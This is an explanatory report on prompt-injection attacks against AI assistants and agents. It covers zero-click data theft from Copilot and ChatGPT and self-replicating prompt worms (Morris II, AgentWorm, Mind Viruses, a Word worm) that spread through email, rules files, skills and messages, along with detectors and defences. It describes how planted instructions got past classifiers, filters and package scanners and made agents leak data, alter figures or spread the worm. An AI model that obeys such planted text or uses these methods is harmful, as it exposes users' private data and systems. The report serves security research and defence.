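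By June 2025, Willison had listed well over a dozen products with this weakness, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that let data out. However, users who connect tools from different suppliers can recreate the weakness, and no single vendor can then fix it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and Teams chats to answer questions. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a flaw found in February 2024 let a phishing email make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

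EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, was a vulnerability in Copilot that let an attacker extract data without a user clicking anything. Researchers at Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the team's account. Only the organisation's employees could use Copilot, but an attacker could send one of them an email.

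Copilot would read that email only if its search retrieved it for one of the employee's questions. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with many sections. Each section was headed with a common workplace topic, such as staff onboarding or leave, and contained the same instructions. They expected the software to split the email into passages that would match different questions. They did not know how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests it retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

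Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the attack got past several safeguards:

- A classifier was supposed to block prompt injections. The email never mentioned AI and read like instructions to the human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The same gap applied to images, which the browser loads without a click.
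- The browser would load images only from approved sites. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch other web addresses on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.
- Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have drawn attention to the email. The email told it not to.

When the employee asked Copilot a question for which it retrieved the email, the answer contained an image address with private data in it, even if the employee had never opened the email. Reddy and Gujral note that this would have looked like a broken image to the employee.

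The attacker could extract anything that was in the context window when Copilot answered this way, including the earlier conversation and any emails, files or chat messages that Copilot had retrieved, but not the rest of the mailbox. In the email, the attacker told the model to choose the most sensitive item.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not need to act. The flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot began removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from external content. Such changes make data harder to extract, but they do not stop a model from following instructions in an email.

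Microsoft said nobody had exploited the EchoLeak flaw against customers, SC Media reported. Microsoft was presumably well placed to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it targeted a real product, not that it had real victims. Researchers had already shown data theft from other live products, including ChatGPT. EchoLeak went further because it worked without the victim directing the assistant to the attacker's text.

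### Similar leaks since EchoLeak

ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that could expose a user's email if the agent was connected to Gmail. An attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and open a web address containing their data. The agent opened the address from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's security logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

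Copilot has also had further data leaks. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, in which one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft site could expose emails, calendar entries and files. On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes the ReLeak attacks, which start with an email, as EchoLeak does, but send the data out by different routes. In one, Bing fetched an image address that contained the data. In another, Copilot created a document containing such an address, and a background service that processes new files opened it. The third used the isolated environment where Copilot runs code, which was not supposed to have open access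 to the internet.

TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Copilot refused a direct instruction to take the data but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement. Cato's researchers built the attacks, using AI agents to write and test the prompts. Microsoft fixed one flaw in September and the other two in November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

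## How the Morris II email worm works

EchoLeak could take data only from employees who had received the attacker's email. A worm starts with a similar email but makes the assistant copy the attacker's instructions into messages to other people, whose assistants may then do the same. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built such a worm to attack email assistants. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, they named it Morris II after the Morris worm of November 1988, which disrupted perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet.

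In the first version of the study, from March 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on 50 emails from the account of one of the researchers. For the January 2025 revision, they used the emails of 20 people, left out a second worm that spread through images, and added a detector called Virtual Donkey.

### A prompt that copies itself

An ordinary prompt makes a model produce an answer. A self-replicating prompt also makes the model copy the prompt into its output, where another model may read it. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote the simplest case as G(*x*) → *x*, where G is the language model and *x* is a prompt that comes out as it went in. The revised definition separates the parts of an email that stay the same from the parts that change:

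G(pre₁ ∥ j ∥ r ∥ m ∥ suf₁) → pre₂ ∥ j ∥ r ∥ m ∥ p₂ ∥ suf₂

The sign ∥ means that one piece of text follows another, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the first and second emails in the chain.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the next email |
|---|---|---|
| pre | Harmless text at the start, such as a greeting | The model writes new text |
| j | A jailbreak, here a role-play | Copied unchanged |
| r | The instruction to copy j, r and m into the output | Copied unchanged |
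| m | The instruction to do something harmful | Copied unchanged |
| p | The payload, which is the result of carrying out m | Different for each victim |
| suf | Harmless text at the end | The model writes new text |

In the main tests, m was an instruction to search the other emails in the model's context window for private information, and p was the resulting list. The attacker's first email contains no such list, because no model has yet read a victim's mail. After *n* − 1 models in a chain have each processed the previous model's output, the result has the same form, preₙ ∥ j ∥ r ∥ m ∥ pₙ ∥ sufₙ.

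If a model carries out m but fails to copy r, the email still leaks data, but the next assistant has no instruction to pass anything on. If it copies r and loses m, the worm can keep spreading without doing the intended harm. Cohen and colleagues report no test without j, so it is unclear how much the jailbreak contributed. Models don't usually refuse to repeat a paragraph, though they might refuse to list confidential details.

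### From one mailbox to the next

Morris II can spread only through applications with four properties:

1. The application accepts messages from other people.
2. It automatically adds those messages to the store that it retrieves from.
3. It exchanges messages with other copies of the same kind of application.
4. It uses retrieved text when it writes those messages.

An email assistant built on RAG can have all four. Suppose an attacker emails Anna, and her assistant stores the message. The assistant is now infected, but the email has no effect until the assistant retrieves it, which can happen in two ways.

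In the first case, Anna asks for help with a new email to Ben and gives the assistant a subject line or a rough draft. The assistant searches its stored emails for ones similar to what she typed. If it retrieves the attacker's email, the model writes the message she asked for, then adds a copy of the attacker's instructions and a list of private details from the other retrieved emails. Anna sends the result, and Ben's assistant stores it. In the second case, Ben writes to Anna first. Her assistant retrieves emails similar to his and drafts an infected reply.

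Either way, Ben's assistant now has a copy of the email and Anna's still has the original. A failed retrieval only delays the worm, because the assistant may retrieve the email for a later draft. Cohen and colleagues called this spread passive, since receiving the email doesn't itself cause the assistant to send anything.

Removing any of the four properties stops the spread. In 2024, the researchers thought the easiest fix was to stop adding new emails to the store, but an assistant without recent emails would be much less useful.

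### The image worm of 2024

The worm that the researchers later left out could spread as soon as it arrived. It targeted an assistant that used a model to sort each incoming email into spam, messages to answer and messages to forward. A surrounding program then acted on that classification. The test email was a real advertisement with a picture, and LLaVA, a small open model, correctly classified it as spam.

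Cohen and colleagues used a method from the earlier work on dialog poisoning to alter the picture until LLaVA gave the classification that triggers forwarding. The program would then forward the whole email, including the picture, so the model never had to write out the prompt. The attacker needed the model's weights, or a similar model to develop the picture on, and had to know exactly which output would make the program forward an email.

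The model also chose the recipients based on eight earlier emails. Across 80 runs, it selected the senders of the first three emails less than 34% of the time and those of the last five more than 50% of the time. The worm's route therefore depended partly on the order in which the assistant listed the user's emails. This test used one advertisement and one small model, so it gives little idea of how often such a worm would work elsewhere.

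### Twenty Enron employees

For the revised study, Cohen and colleagues wrote a simple email assistant and ran it mainly on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used real emails from a public archive from Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They picked 20 employees at random and built a store of 101 emails for each, with 50 the employee had received, 50 the employee had sent, and one containing the worm.

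The assistant produced 3,000 drafts. A third were new emails based on a subject line, a third expanded a text that the employee had written, and a third were replies. The researchers measured success as

combined success rate = P(retrieved) × P(copied and payload produced | retrieved)

With 20 emails in the context window, the rate was about 20% for replies and expanded drafts. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the worm would reach a new client about once in every five emails a user sent or received. That assumes each recipient uses a vulnerable assistant and is not already infected. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line, because the worm opened with a paragraph about Enron and the subject lines did not mention the company.

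A copy counted as a success only if the output contained j, r and m unchanged, although a slightly altered version might have worked just as well. The payload counted as a success if the output contained even one item of private data from the retrieved emails.

The choice of 20 emails matters because context size affects the two factors in opposite ways. This is clearest in the 2024 results for Gemini Pro.

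| Emails in context (store of 50) | Worm retrieved | Copied with payload, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% |

When the context held few emails, the software seldom retrieved the worm, but the model always followed the worm's instructions if it was included. The software usually retrieved the worm when the context held many emails, but the model then often failed to follow the instructions. The worm's position among the emails also affected Gemini Pro when the context held 30 or 50 emails. Position made no difference to GPT-4, on which the researchers also tested the text worm in 2024.

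### Twenty hops

A worm also has to survive repeated copying. Cohen and colleagues arranged the 20 employees in a random order and had each one's assistant write an email to the next employee, with the previous email in its context. They did this for 50 different orders, producing 1,000 drafts for each context size. They put the worm into the context every time, so the test measured only whether the models copied it and produced the payload.

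The success rate stayed above 90% up to the 11th hop for contexts of 10 to 100 emails, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th hop, depending on the size of the context. The researchers attribute the fall to randomness in the model's output, but randomness alone doesn't quite explain the pattern. If every hop had the same chance of failure, a rate of 40% at the 20th hop would imply about 60% at the 11th. Copying evidently became less reliable further down the chain, perhaps because small changes in the surrounding text built up.

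Success depended heavily on the model. With 10 emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still succeeded nearly 100% of the time at the 20th hop, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen to 64%. A language model can therefore copy a worm faithfully through a long chain. Both models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times, so we cannot predict from these rates how often a current model would copy the worm.

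### Retrieval in a real mailbox

The 20% success rate depends heavily on the size of the store. When the assistant worked on one of an employee's emails, the researchers left that email out of the search, so 100 remained, including the worm. If the assistant retrieved 20 of those, an email picked at random from the 100 would have been in the context 20% of the time.

The researchers' retrieval tests suggest that the worm had little advantage over an ordinary email. They compared five opening paragraphs of equal length. When the software retrieved 70% of the store, random selection would have found the worm 70% of the time. The software found it 77.1% of the time when the email opened with the Enron paragraph, the best of the five, and 19.5% of the time when it opened with congratulations.

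The embedding model also affected how often the software found the version about Enron. When the software retrieved 60% of the store, the rate was 57.1% with Google's embedding model, 34.7% with a mid-sized open model and 19.9% with a small one.

Suppose a mailbox holds 10,000 emails and the assistant still retrieves 20. If it retrieves the worm as often as the average email, the worm is in the context for one draft in 500, so it spreads at least a hundred times more slowly than in the test. The difference could be smaller in practice, for example if the assistant favours recent messages or those from the same conversation.

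Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found an even larger obstacle. When they planted malicious text in 11 standard document collections and asked ordinary questions, the system never retrieved the unoptimised text. After they added a short string of optimised tokens to the front, the system retrieved it nearly every time, even from collections with millions of documents. The attacker needs paid access to the embedding model and must choose a target question. Optimising for one question cost as little as $0.21.

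This shows that a large mailbox would not protect a user against an attacker who can guess what the user will ask. The method might not help a worm, however, because the optimised opening belongs to pre, which the model replaces at each hop, so the second victim would receive the instructions without it. The worm would keep the advantage only if the copied part contained the optimised tokens and those tokens matched the emails of many different people.

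Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often the assistant retrieves these later copies. In the retrieval tests, they put the original worm, with its paragraph about Enron, into every employee's store. In the hop test, they assumed the assistant would retrieve the worm. A later copy opens with a normal business message, which might make it easier to retrieve when the same two people write about the same subject again, and harder to retrieve otherwise.

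*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a third version of the study that appeared at a security conference, renames the worm RAGworm. Its abstract reports a much faster spread, with each client infecting 20 new ones within one to three days. At the earlier success rate of one in five, infecting 20 clients would take about 100 emails, each between an infected user and a different person with a vulnerable assistant. Few people exchange that many emails with new contacts in three days, so the figure must depend on busy mailboxes, a higher success rate or both. The abstract describes the growth as "super-linear", while Brodt and colleagues describe the spread in the same research as "sublinear".

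### Who receives the data and who could notice

Morris II sends the stolen data to the victim's own correspondents, not to the attacker, because the prompt affects the text that the model writes but the email program sets the recipient. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the purpose of the leak as embarrassing people. An attacker could presumably collect some of the data by emailing an infected user again and waiting for the assistant's reply, though each reply would reveal only what the assistant had retrieved for that email.

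Some of the leaked data is also wrong. In a separate test of 1,000 drafts, the researchers changed the worm to collect only email addresses. With 10 emails in the context, 26% of the addresses in the output were not in any of those emails. With 100 emails, the share was 37%. Gemini 1.5 Flash often invented a plausible address from a colleague's name. The F1 score, which combines completeness and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 with 10 emails to 0.58 with 100.

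Cohen and colleagues call the worm zero-click, which fairly describes the infection because the victim doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the application must still index, retrieve and process the email automatically. In the revised study, the user also sends each infected draft. Anyone who read the draft before sending it would be likely to notice its block of odd instructions and numbered list of private information.

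The researchers accept this limit. An attacker could hide the copied instructions with invisible characters, but the list of phone numbers would remain visible. In 2024, they argued that developers should not rely on users to make up for a flaw in a product, and that users can't check replies before they go out if an assistant sends them by itself. A single phishing link would also be easier to overlook than a list of phone numbers.

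The researchers ran the tests for both the 2024 study and the January 2025 revision on software they had written themselves, partly to avoid releasing a worm. The assistant used real commercial models but lacked the filters, permissions and retrieval methods of a commercial email product. According to *AgentWorm* (2026), no earlier work had shown a fully autonomous chain of infection in a production-scale system. But the code page that Cohen and colleagues published with the 2025 version lists an end-to-end demonstration outside their own software, on Gemini in Google Workspace.

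The researchers sent the first version to OpenAI and Google before publishing it. Google replied on 30 January 2024 that the findings were intended behaviour, and its AI red team later asked for a meeting about possible mitigations. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the attack "a natural extension of prompt injection" in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*.

The March 2024 paper predicted that worms of this kind would appear in real products within two or three years. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy disclosed a prompt that copies itself between Word documents through Microsoft's Copilot. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the prompt still worked after a patch and a model upgrade. Like Morris II, this was a researcher's demonstration, but it used a product in everyday use.

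### Virtual Donkey

A self-replicating prompt has to appear in both a model's input and its output. Cohen and colleagues added a detector in 2025 that looks for this repetition. They named it Virtual Donkey after a weapon in the video game *Worms*.

Each time the assistant writes a draft, the detector compares it with every email in the model's input, using three standard measures of overlap. BLEU counts short sequences of words that the two texts share, METEOR also counts near matches, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. The detector keeps the highest score on each measure and passes the three scores to a small classifier. If the classifier finds a worm, the program warns the user, who decides whether to send the email.

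The researchers considered several alternatives to Virtual Donkey. A second language model could check each draft, but this would add cost and delay. A length limit would flag long ordinary emails, and detectors trained on known jailbreaks may miss new ones. Storing only emails from known senders would help against the attacker's first message, but much less against later ones, which come from colleagues and other regular contacts. Virtual Donkey needs no extra call to a language model and doesn't depend on who sent the email.

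To train and test the Virtual Donkey classifier, Cohen and colleagues generated 10,000 replies for 100 Enron employees, half of them with the worm in the context. They used 70% of the replies for training and the rest for testing. With the threshold set to catch every worm, the classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean replies.

Even this rate could be a nuisance in ordinary use. If one draft in 10,000 contained a worm, the detector would raise about 150 false alarms for each real one, and users might well learn to dismiss the warning.

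The abstract of the January 2025 version describes the detector as robust against unfamiliar worms. The researchers tested this with three new payloads, 20 other jailbreaks and a different set of emails, from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. The detailed results, in an appendix, are less reassuring.

| Test set | True positive rate, default threshold | False positive rate, default threshold | False positive rate when catching every worm |
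|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm, Enron emails | 1.000 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| New payload: cowboy persona | 1.000 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| New payload: phishing link | 0.993 | 0.013 | 0.822 |
| New payload: advertising | 0.999 | 0.016 | 0.877 |
| Other jailbreaks | 0.988 | 0.026 | 0.486 |
| Clinton emails | 0.936 | 0.123 | 0.864 |

At the default threshold, the detector performed well on new payloads and new jailbreaks in Enron emails. It did worse on the Clinton emails, where it missed 6% of the worm replies and flagged 12% of the clean ones. A company would therefore need to test it on its own mail before relying on it. To catch every worm, which the researchers consider essential, the detector had to flag between 49% and 88% of clean emails in four of the five new tests, which is too many for the assistant to be usable.

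The missed worms may be less dangerous than they look. Cohen and colleagues labelled a reply as a worm if the worm's prompt had been in the model's input, apparently without checking whether the model had copied the prompt into its reply. A reply without a copy would not infect anyone, and a detector of this kind would see it as clean. If most of the misses were failed copies, the default threshold would be the sensible choice and the last column would matter little.

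The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the Virtual Donkey detector against attempts to evade it, and they expect that it may be vulnerable to worms designed to do so. All three measures compare wording, so a prompt reworded at each hop could score low and still work. Such a worm would be harder to build, because each new version would have to make the next model both follow its instructions and reword it again. The code page for the 2025 version lists a later form of the detector, DonkeyRail, with a true positive rate of 1.0, a false positive rate of 0.017 and a delay of 7.6–38.3 milliseconds.

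## Worms that spread between agents through files and messages

Morris II could spread only after a search retrieved it from a mailbox and a person sent the infected draft. In many newer agents, a worm needs neither step. These agents keep files that the software loads at every start, so text planted there doesn't depend on retrieval, and they message each other without human approval.

In *Prompt Infection* (October 2024), Lee and Tiwari described an injected prompt that passes from one model to the next in a group of cooperating agents. Worms that also use an agent's own files followed in 2026.

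### Files that load themselves

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, reduce this kind of worm to three events in a fixed order:

W(*f*) ≺ R(*f*) ≺ A

The agent writes the attacker's text to a file, which the software later loads into the context window. With the text in its context, the agent then does something risky, such as messaging other agents. Each step is normal by itself, since people want their agents to take notes, read them and send messages, so permissions alone can't separate the worm from ordinary work. Zha and Wang found that the worm stayed in place but could not spread when they turned off messaging, and that it could spread but not stay when they turned off file writing.

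They also wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for files that the agent can change and the software will later load. It found 31 such files or similar stores in three open-source agent frameworks. The paper withholds the frameworks' names until their maintainers have fixed the problem. The stores most useful to an attacker hold scheduled tasks. The software wakes the agent at intervals to check these tasks, so the agent can follow planted instructions while its owner is away.

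In the tests, a single message infected a chain of three agents. In one chain, the attack spread from one framework to another without changes. However, the paper records most of these results as ticks in a table, without the number of attempts. The results show that such chains are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

### AgentWorm's three routes

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026, according to the project. Each instance has an identity file, which describes the agent's personality, and a rules file, which contains its working instructions. The software loads both at the start of every session without checking who wrote them. OpenClaw connects to more than 50 messaging services. Users can also add "skills", packages of instructions and code from a public marketplace that scans them for malware but does not require human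 review.

The worm in *AgentWorm* writes itself into two parts of the rules file. The first is the list of steps for starting a session, where the worm makes the agent carry out the attacker's chosen action every time a session starts. The second is a rule for group chats that makes the agent pass the worm on when it replies. An agent that refuses the harmful action may still follow the group chat rule and infect others.

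The researchers tested three routes from one agent to the next:

- **Web page:** the infected agent posts a link in a shared chat. The next agent opens the page and copies the instructions into its rules file.
- **Skill package:** the infected agent recommends a package whose setup instructions add the worm to the rules file.
- **Direct message:** the infected agent sends the text itself, asks the other agent to paste back what it saved, and corrects any differences.

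They combined each route with three harmful actions: collecting details about the host computer, wasting its resources, and fetching new instructions from a web address.

### Results of 2,250 trials

All the trials used an unmodified version of OpenClaw on a closed network. The agents ran on one computer and could communicate only through a program that simulated a chat channel. The researchers scripted the first agent's infection, the attacker's web pages and the routine test messages, and installed the skill packages in advance. The agents decided everything else. An infected agent could try to infect each victim up to three times, with up to eight conversation turns per attempt.

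A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the worm, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and then included the worm in its reply to a routine message in a new channel. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of route, action and model.

| Route | Minimax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 | Nemotron-3-Super | Kimi-K2.5 | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 66% | 73% | 39% | 42% | 37% | 51% |
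| Skill package | 91% | 89% | 90% | 87% | 53% | 82% |
| Direct message | 96% | 71% | 39% | 39% | 31% | 55% |
| All routes | 84% | 78% | 56% | 56% | 40% | 63% |

Skill packages worked best overall, perhaps because agents expect a package to come with setup instructions. But the packages were already installed, so the 82% probably doesn't reflect some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as the marketplace's malware scan. The test also included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

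Giving the attacker up to three attempts instead of one raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 54% to 78%, but GLM-5's only from 48% to 56%.

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that success depends entirely on the route and not on the harmful action. With GLM-5 and the direct message, the worm succeeded 62% of the time when its task was to collect details about the computer, but 16% when its task was to fetch new orders. Kimi-K2.5 saved the worm in 65% of trials but carried out the action in only 48%, because it often rejected the planted commands after the restart.

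The researchers adapted the skill route to Hermes Agent, a separate framework, to test whether the weakness was specific to OpenClaw. Hermes scans new packages against more than 65 rules and blocked the original versions every time. Reworded versions got through, and the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

### How long the worm lasts and how far it travels

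In another 90 tests, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times. The worm was still in the rules file every time. Agents carried out the harmful action after 78–90% of restarts on average, depending on the route.

The researchers then let the worm travel through chains of agents for up to five hops. It averaged 4.8 hops through skill packages, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. With skill packages and web pages, an infected agent passes on only a recommendation or a link, and each victim gets a fresh copy of the worm from the source. With direct messages, a model has to reproduce the text, and the wording weakens along the way. For instance, an order from a coordinator may turn into a suggestion from a peer.

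The average length and the 74% success rate per hop imply that almost every direct-message chain broke before the fifth hop. The worm copies itself more accurately through the other two routes, but they depend on a page or package that someone could take down. Removing it would prevent new infections from that source but would not clean the agents already infected.

The researchers expect the worm to spread more slowly in real chats, where the agent has other messages to attend to and people may notice a strange request, but they also projected an epidemic across all 40,000 OpenClaw instances.

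### Sandboxing and written rules

OpenClaw already included a sandbox setting that prevented every infection in 180 trials with four of the models. The sandbox runs the agent's tools in a sealed container and discards any file changes when the session ends, so the worm never reaches the real rules file. It presumably also stops the agent from keeping useful changes to its own rules, which may be one reason to leave it off.

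Restricting the commands that an agent could run blocked all three harmful actions but often failed to stop the worm from spreading. Agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. The overall success rate fell to zero because an attack had to complete every stage to count as a success, which made the restriction look much more effective than it was. An attacker could later switch to an action that needs no blocked command.

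The researchers also tried adding written safety rules, modelled on ones that OpenClaw users had published.

| Rules added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| General caution about links, commands and outside actions | 55% |
| The above, and treat outside content as data | 53% |
| The above, and never edit your own files at an outsider's request | 37% |

Even the strictest safety rules often failed. Once the worm is in the agent's files, the model reads it alongside those rules and gives both the same authority. The model then tends to follow the worm, whose numbered steps are more specific than the rules.

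In April 2026, the researchers examined OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. Of the 82 they could parse, none turned on the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. None of those three came from the 14 active deployments or the 36 backups of configurations that people had used. Most of the backups required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't stop a worm that arrives through a chat the agent already reads. People who publish their settings may not be typical users, so we can't infer from the survey how many of the 40,000 instances were exposed.

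### Open persuasion between agents

AgentWorm presents its instructions as routine setup. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied a more open method, in which an agent adopts an idea or goal and tries to persuade other agents to adopt it. They define a mind virus as an idea that makes the agents that adopt it pass it on. The researchers mostly used a language model to write and revise the starting texts, keeping those that spread best.

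In their first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One began with the idea in its instructions and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the idea.

Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. In one run, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 took up whale conservation, wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers. A text advocating AI supremacy spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

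Seriously harmful actions were rare even on Gemini. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to send a command to the cloud service that hosted it. More often, the agents wrote files to help the idea last or spread. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, the ideas seldom spread beyond that teammate.

### Identity files and chains of 20 hops

The second setting resembled a large network of agents that meet briefly. Each agent had an identity file, modelled on OpenClaw's, that the software loaded at every start. Two agents could exchange messages for ten turns each, after which the software erased their context windows and kept only their files. An infected agent then met new agents that had not seen the idea.

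Ideas often changed as they passed along the chain. A text promoting American dominance became a note about how agents depend on Linux and common processors. The note was still spreading but no longer carried the attacker's message. The texts that kept their meaning usually included instructions for agents to copy at least part of them word for word, much as Morris II did.

The researchers also tested four texts, each meant to make agents take a specific action: advertise a cryptocurrency, tamper with a programmer's version-control tool, delete files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth text, meant to steal secrets, failed completely on Haiku.

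Agents that had saved the text in the identity file infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that had saved it in another file. The second group failed mainly because they never passed the text on properly, which happened in 68% of their meetings. The other agent refused in only 14%.

Zha and Wang found that models obeyed planted text more often when the software loaded it as part of the user's request than when it loaded it with the operator's instructions, where an identity file normally goes. This can be reconciled with the result in *Mind Viruses* because Zha and Wang compared two kinds of text that load automatically, while the other files in *Mind Viruses* had no effect unless the agent opened them. Both results fit the view that the worm depends most on automatic loading.

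In the longest test, all four action texts survived 20 hops. But the researchers ran 20 meetings at each hop and continued with whichever agents became infected, so a text could fail in most of its meetings and still reach the end. The researchers also erased every file except the identity file, a step they describe as very artificial.

This test was still harder in one respect than the 20-hop test of Morris II, because the next agent had to agree to save the text. The Morris II test measured only the copying. Some copies changed as they spread, and a few of the new versions spread better than the originals. One successful change credited the text to a named agent, which made it look more trustworthy.

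### Which agents resisted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely. When the researchers put a text in its identity file, it deleted the text and warned the agent targeted for infection. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its identity file was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, but here it was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's general ability therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance, and resistance to one kind of text may not extend to another.

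Agents with no task and no defined identity were the easiest to infect. Giving agents coding work reduced the spread, mostly because infected agents focused on the work and failed to pass the text on. A colourful personality gave no protection, and an agent playing a pirate accepted the installation script in character.

Agents were more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues built an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to develop posts that would spread there. Some posts infected the first reader, but that reader's own posts were too diluted to infect anyone else. The researchers had some success only with an installation script that overwrote the identity file directly. With Gemini 3 Flash, about 60% of attempts then led to a new infection. They also searched real Moltbook posts up to March 2026 and found several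 attempts but no clear case of continued spread between agents.

### One warning paragraph

Adding one paragraph to the identity file stopped all four action texts. The paragraph explained that some agents had picked up self-spreading ideas, and that one sign of such an idea was a request to do something and pass the request on to the next agent. Some of the warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the text from its own file.

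The researchers then tried to develop texts that would get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 rounds and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond one hop. Texts tend to die out unless they contain a clear instruction to spread, but such an instruction makes them match the warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that a jailbreak might solve this problem for the attacker, though they did not test one.

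It is unclear why this paragraph worked so much better than the rules in the *AgentWorm* tests, where the worm still succeeded 37% of the time under the strictest rules. One possible reason is that the paragraph describes the pattern of a worm, while the rules mostly list things the agent must not do. The models and attacks also differed. AgentWorm could arrive in a skill package, which an agent may not recognize as a message from another agent. Testing the paragraph against AgentWorm would show how much of the difference comes from its wording.

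*Mind Viruses* concludes that the threat is real but currently limited, partly because an attacker often has easier options. If several agents share one computer, for example, taking over one of them may be enough. A worm becomes more useful when the attacker can reach the agent with valuable permissions only through other agents.

### Hidden text in Word documents

A prompt can also spread through ordinary documents, without agents exchanging messages. The worm that Håkon Måløy disclosed in July 2026 starts with a Word file containing white text in a small font. A reader doesn't see the text, but Word removes the formatting before passing it to Copilot, so the model receives the full instructions. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, one instruction tells Copilot to change figures and another tells it to copy the prompt into its output.

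In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved the financial figures in a report and copied the hidden prompt into the new document. Anyone who later used that document as a source for Copilot could produce another infected file, even if the original no longer existed. iTnews reports that the user doesn't have to select the infected file, because Copilot may find it while searching their OneDrive.

This worm still needs people to spread it by drafting documents with Copilot and sharing them, so it resembles Morris II more than AgentWorm. It is harder to spot than Morris II because a halved figure in a long report looks like any other figure, unlike the text that Morris II added to an email.

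Måløy told Microsoft about the problem on 6 March. In early April, a new version of Copilot's editing feature stopped his original prompt, but a reworded one worked. Microsoft opened a second case and, on 14 July, moved Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5. iTnews reports that Måløy had got around this fix by the next day, using the newer GPT-5.6. He published his findings on 28 July, 144 days after his first report, but withheld the exact wording of the prompt.

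Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, noted without surprise that no fix covered the whole class of attack when Måløy disclosed the worm. Måløy explains that a model has to read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text has already influenced the model. A separate filter would face the same problem, since it would need to be about as capable as the model it protects. This may be too pessimistic about worms in particular. A detector like Virtual Donkey could flag long passages that appear in both the source and the new document, although quotations and standard clauses would cause false alarms.

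OpenAI disclosed self-replicating injections in September 2026 as well, though in simulations and not in a product.

### Prompt worms and malware that uses a model

News reports may use "AI worm" both for a worm that spreads between AI agents through files and messages and for one that uses a language model to break into computers. The second kind would exploit software flaws, as the original Morris worm did, but it could use the model to look for flaws in each new machine and write the code to exploit them. The model would be the attacker's tool, and the victim would not need to have an AI assistant.

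A prompt worm spreads by getting the model that receives it to follow and copy its text. Zha and Wang's chains required no conventional software flaw, and *AgentWorm* excluded such flaws from its tests. The infected agents used only the permissions they already had.

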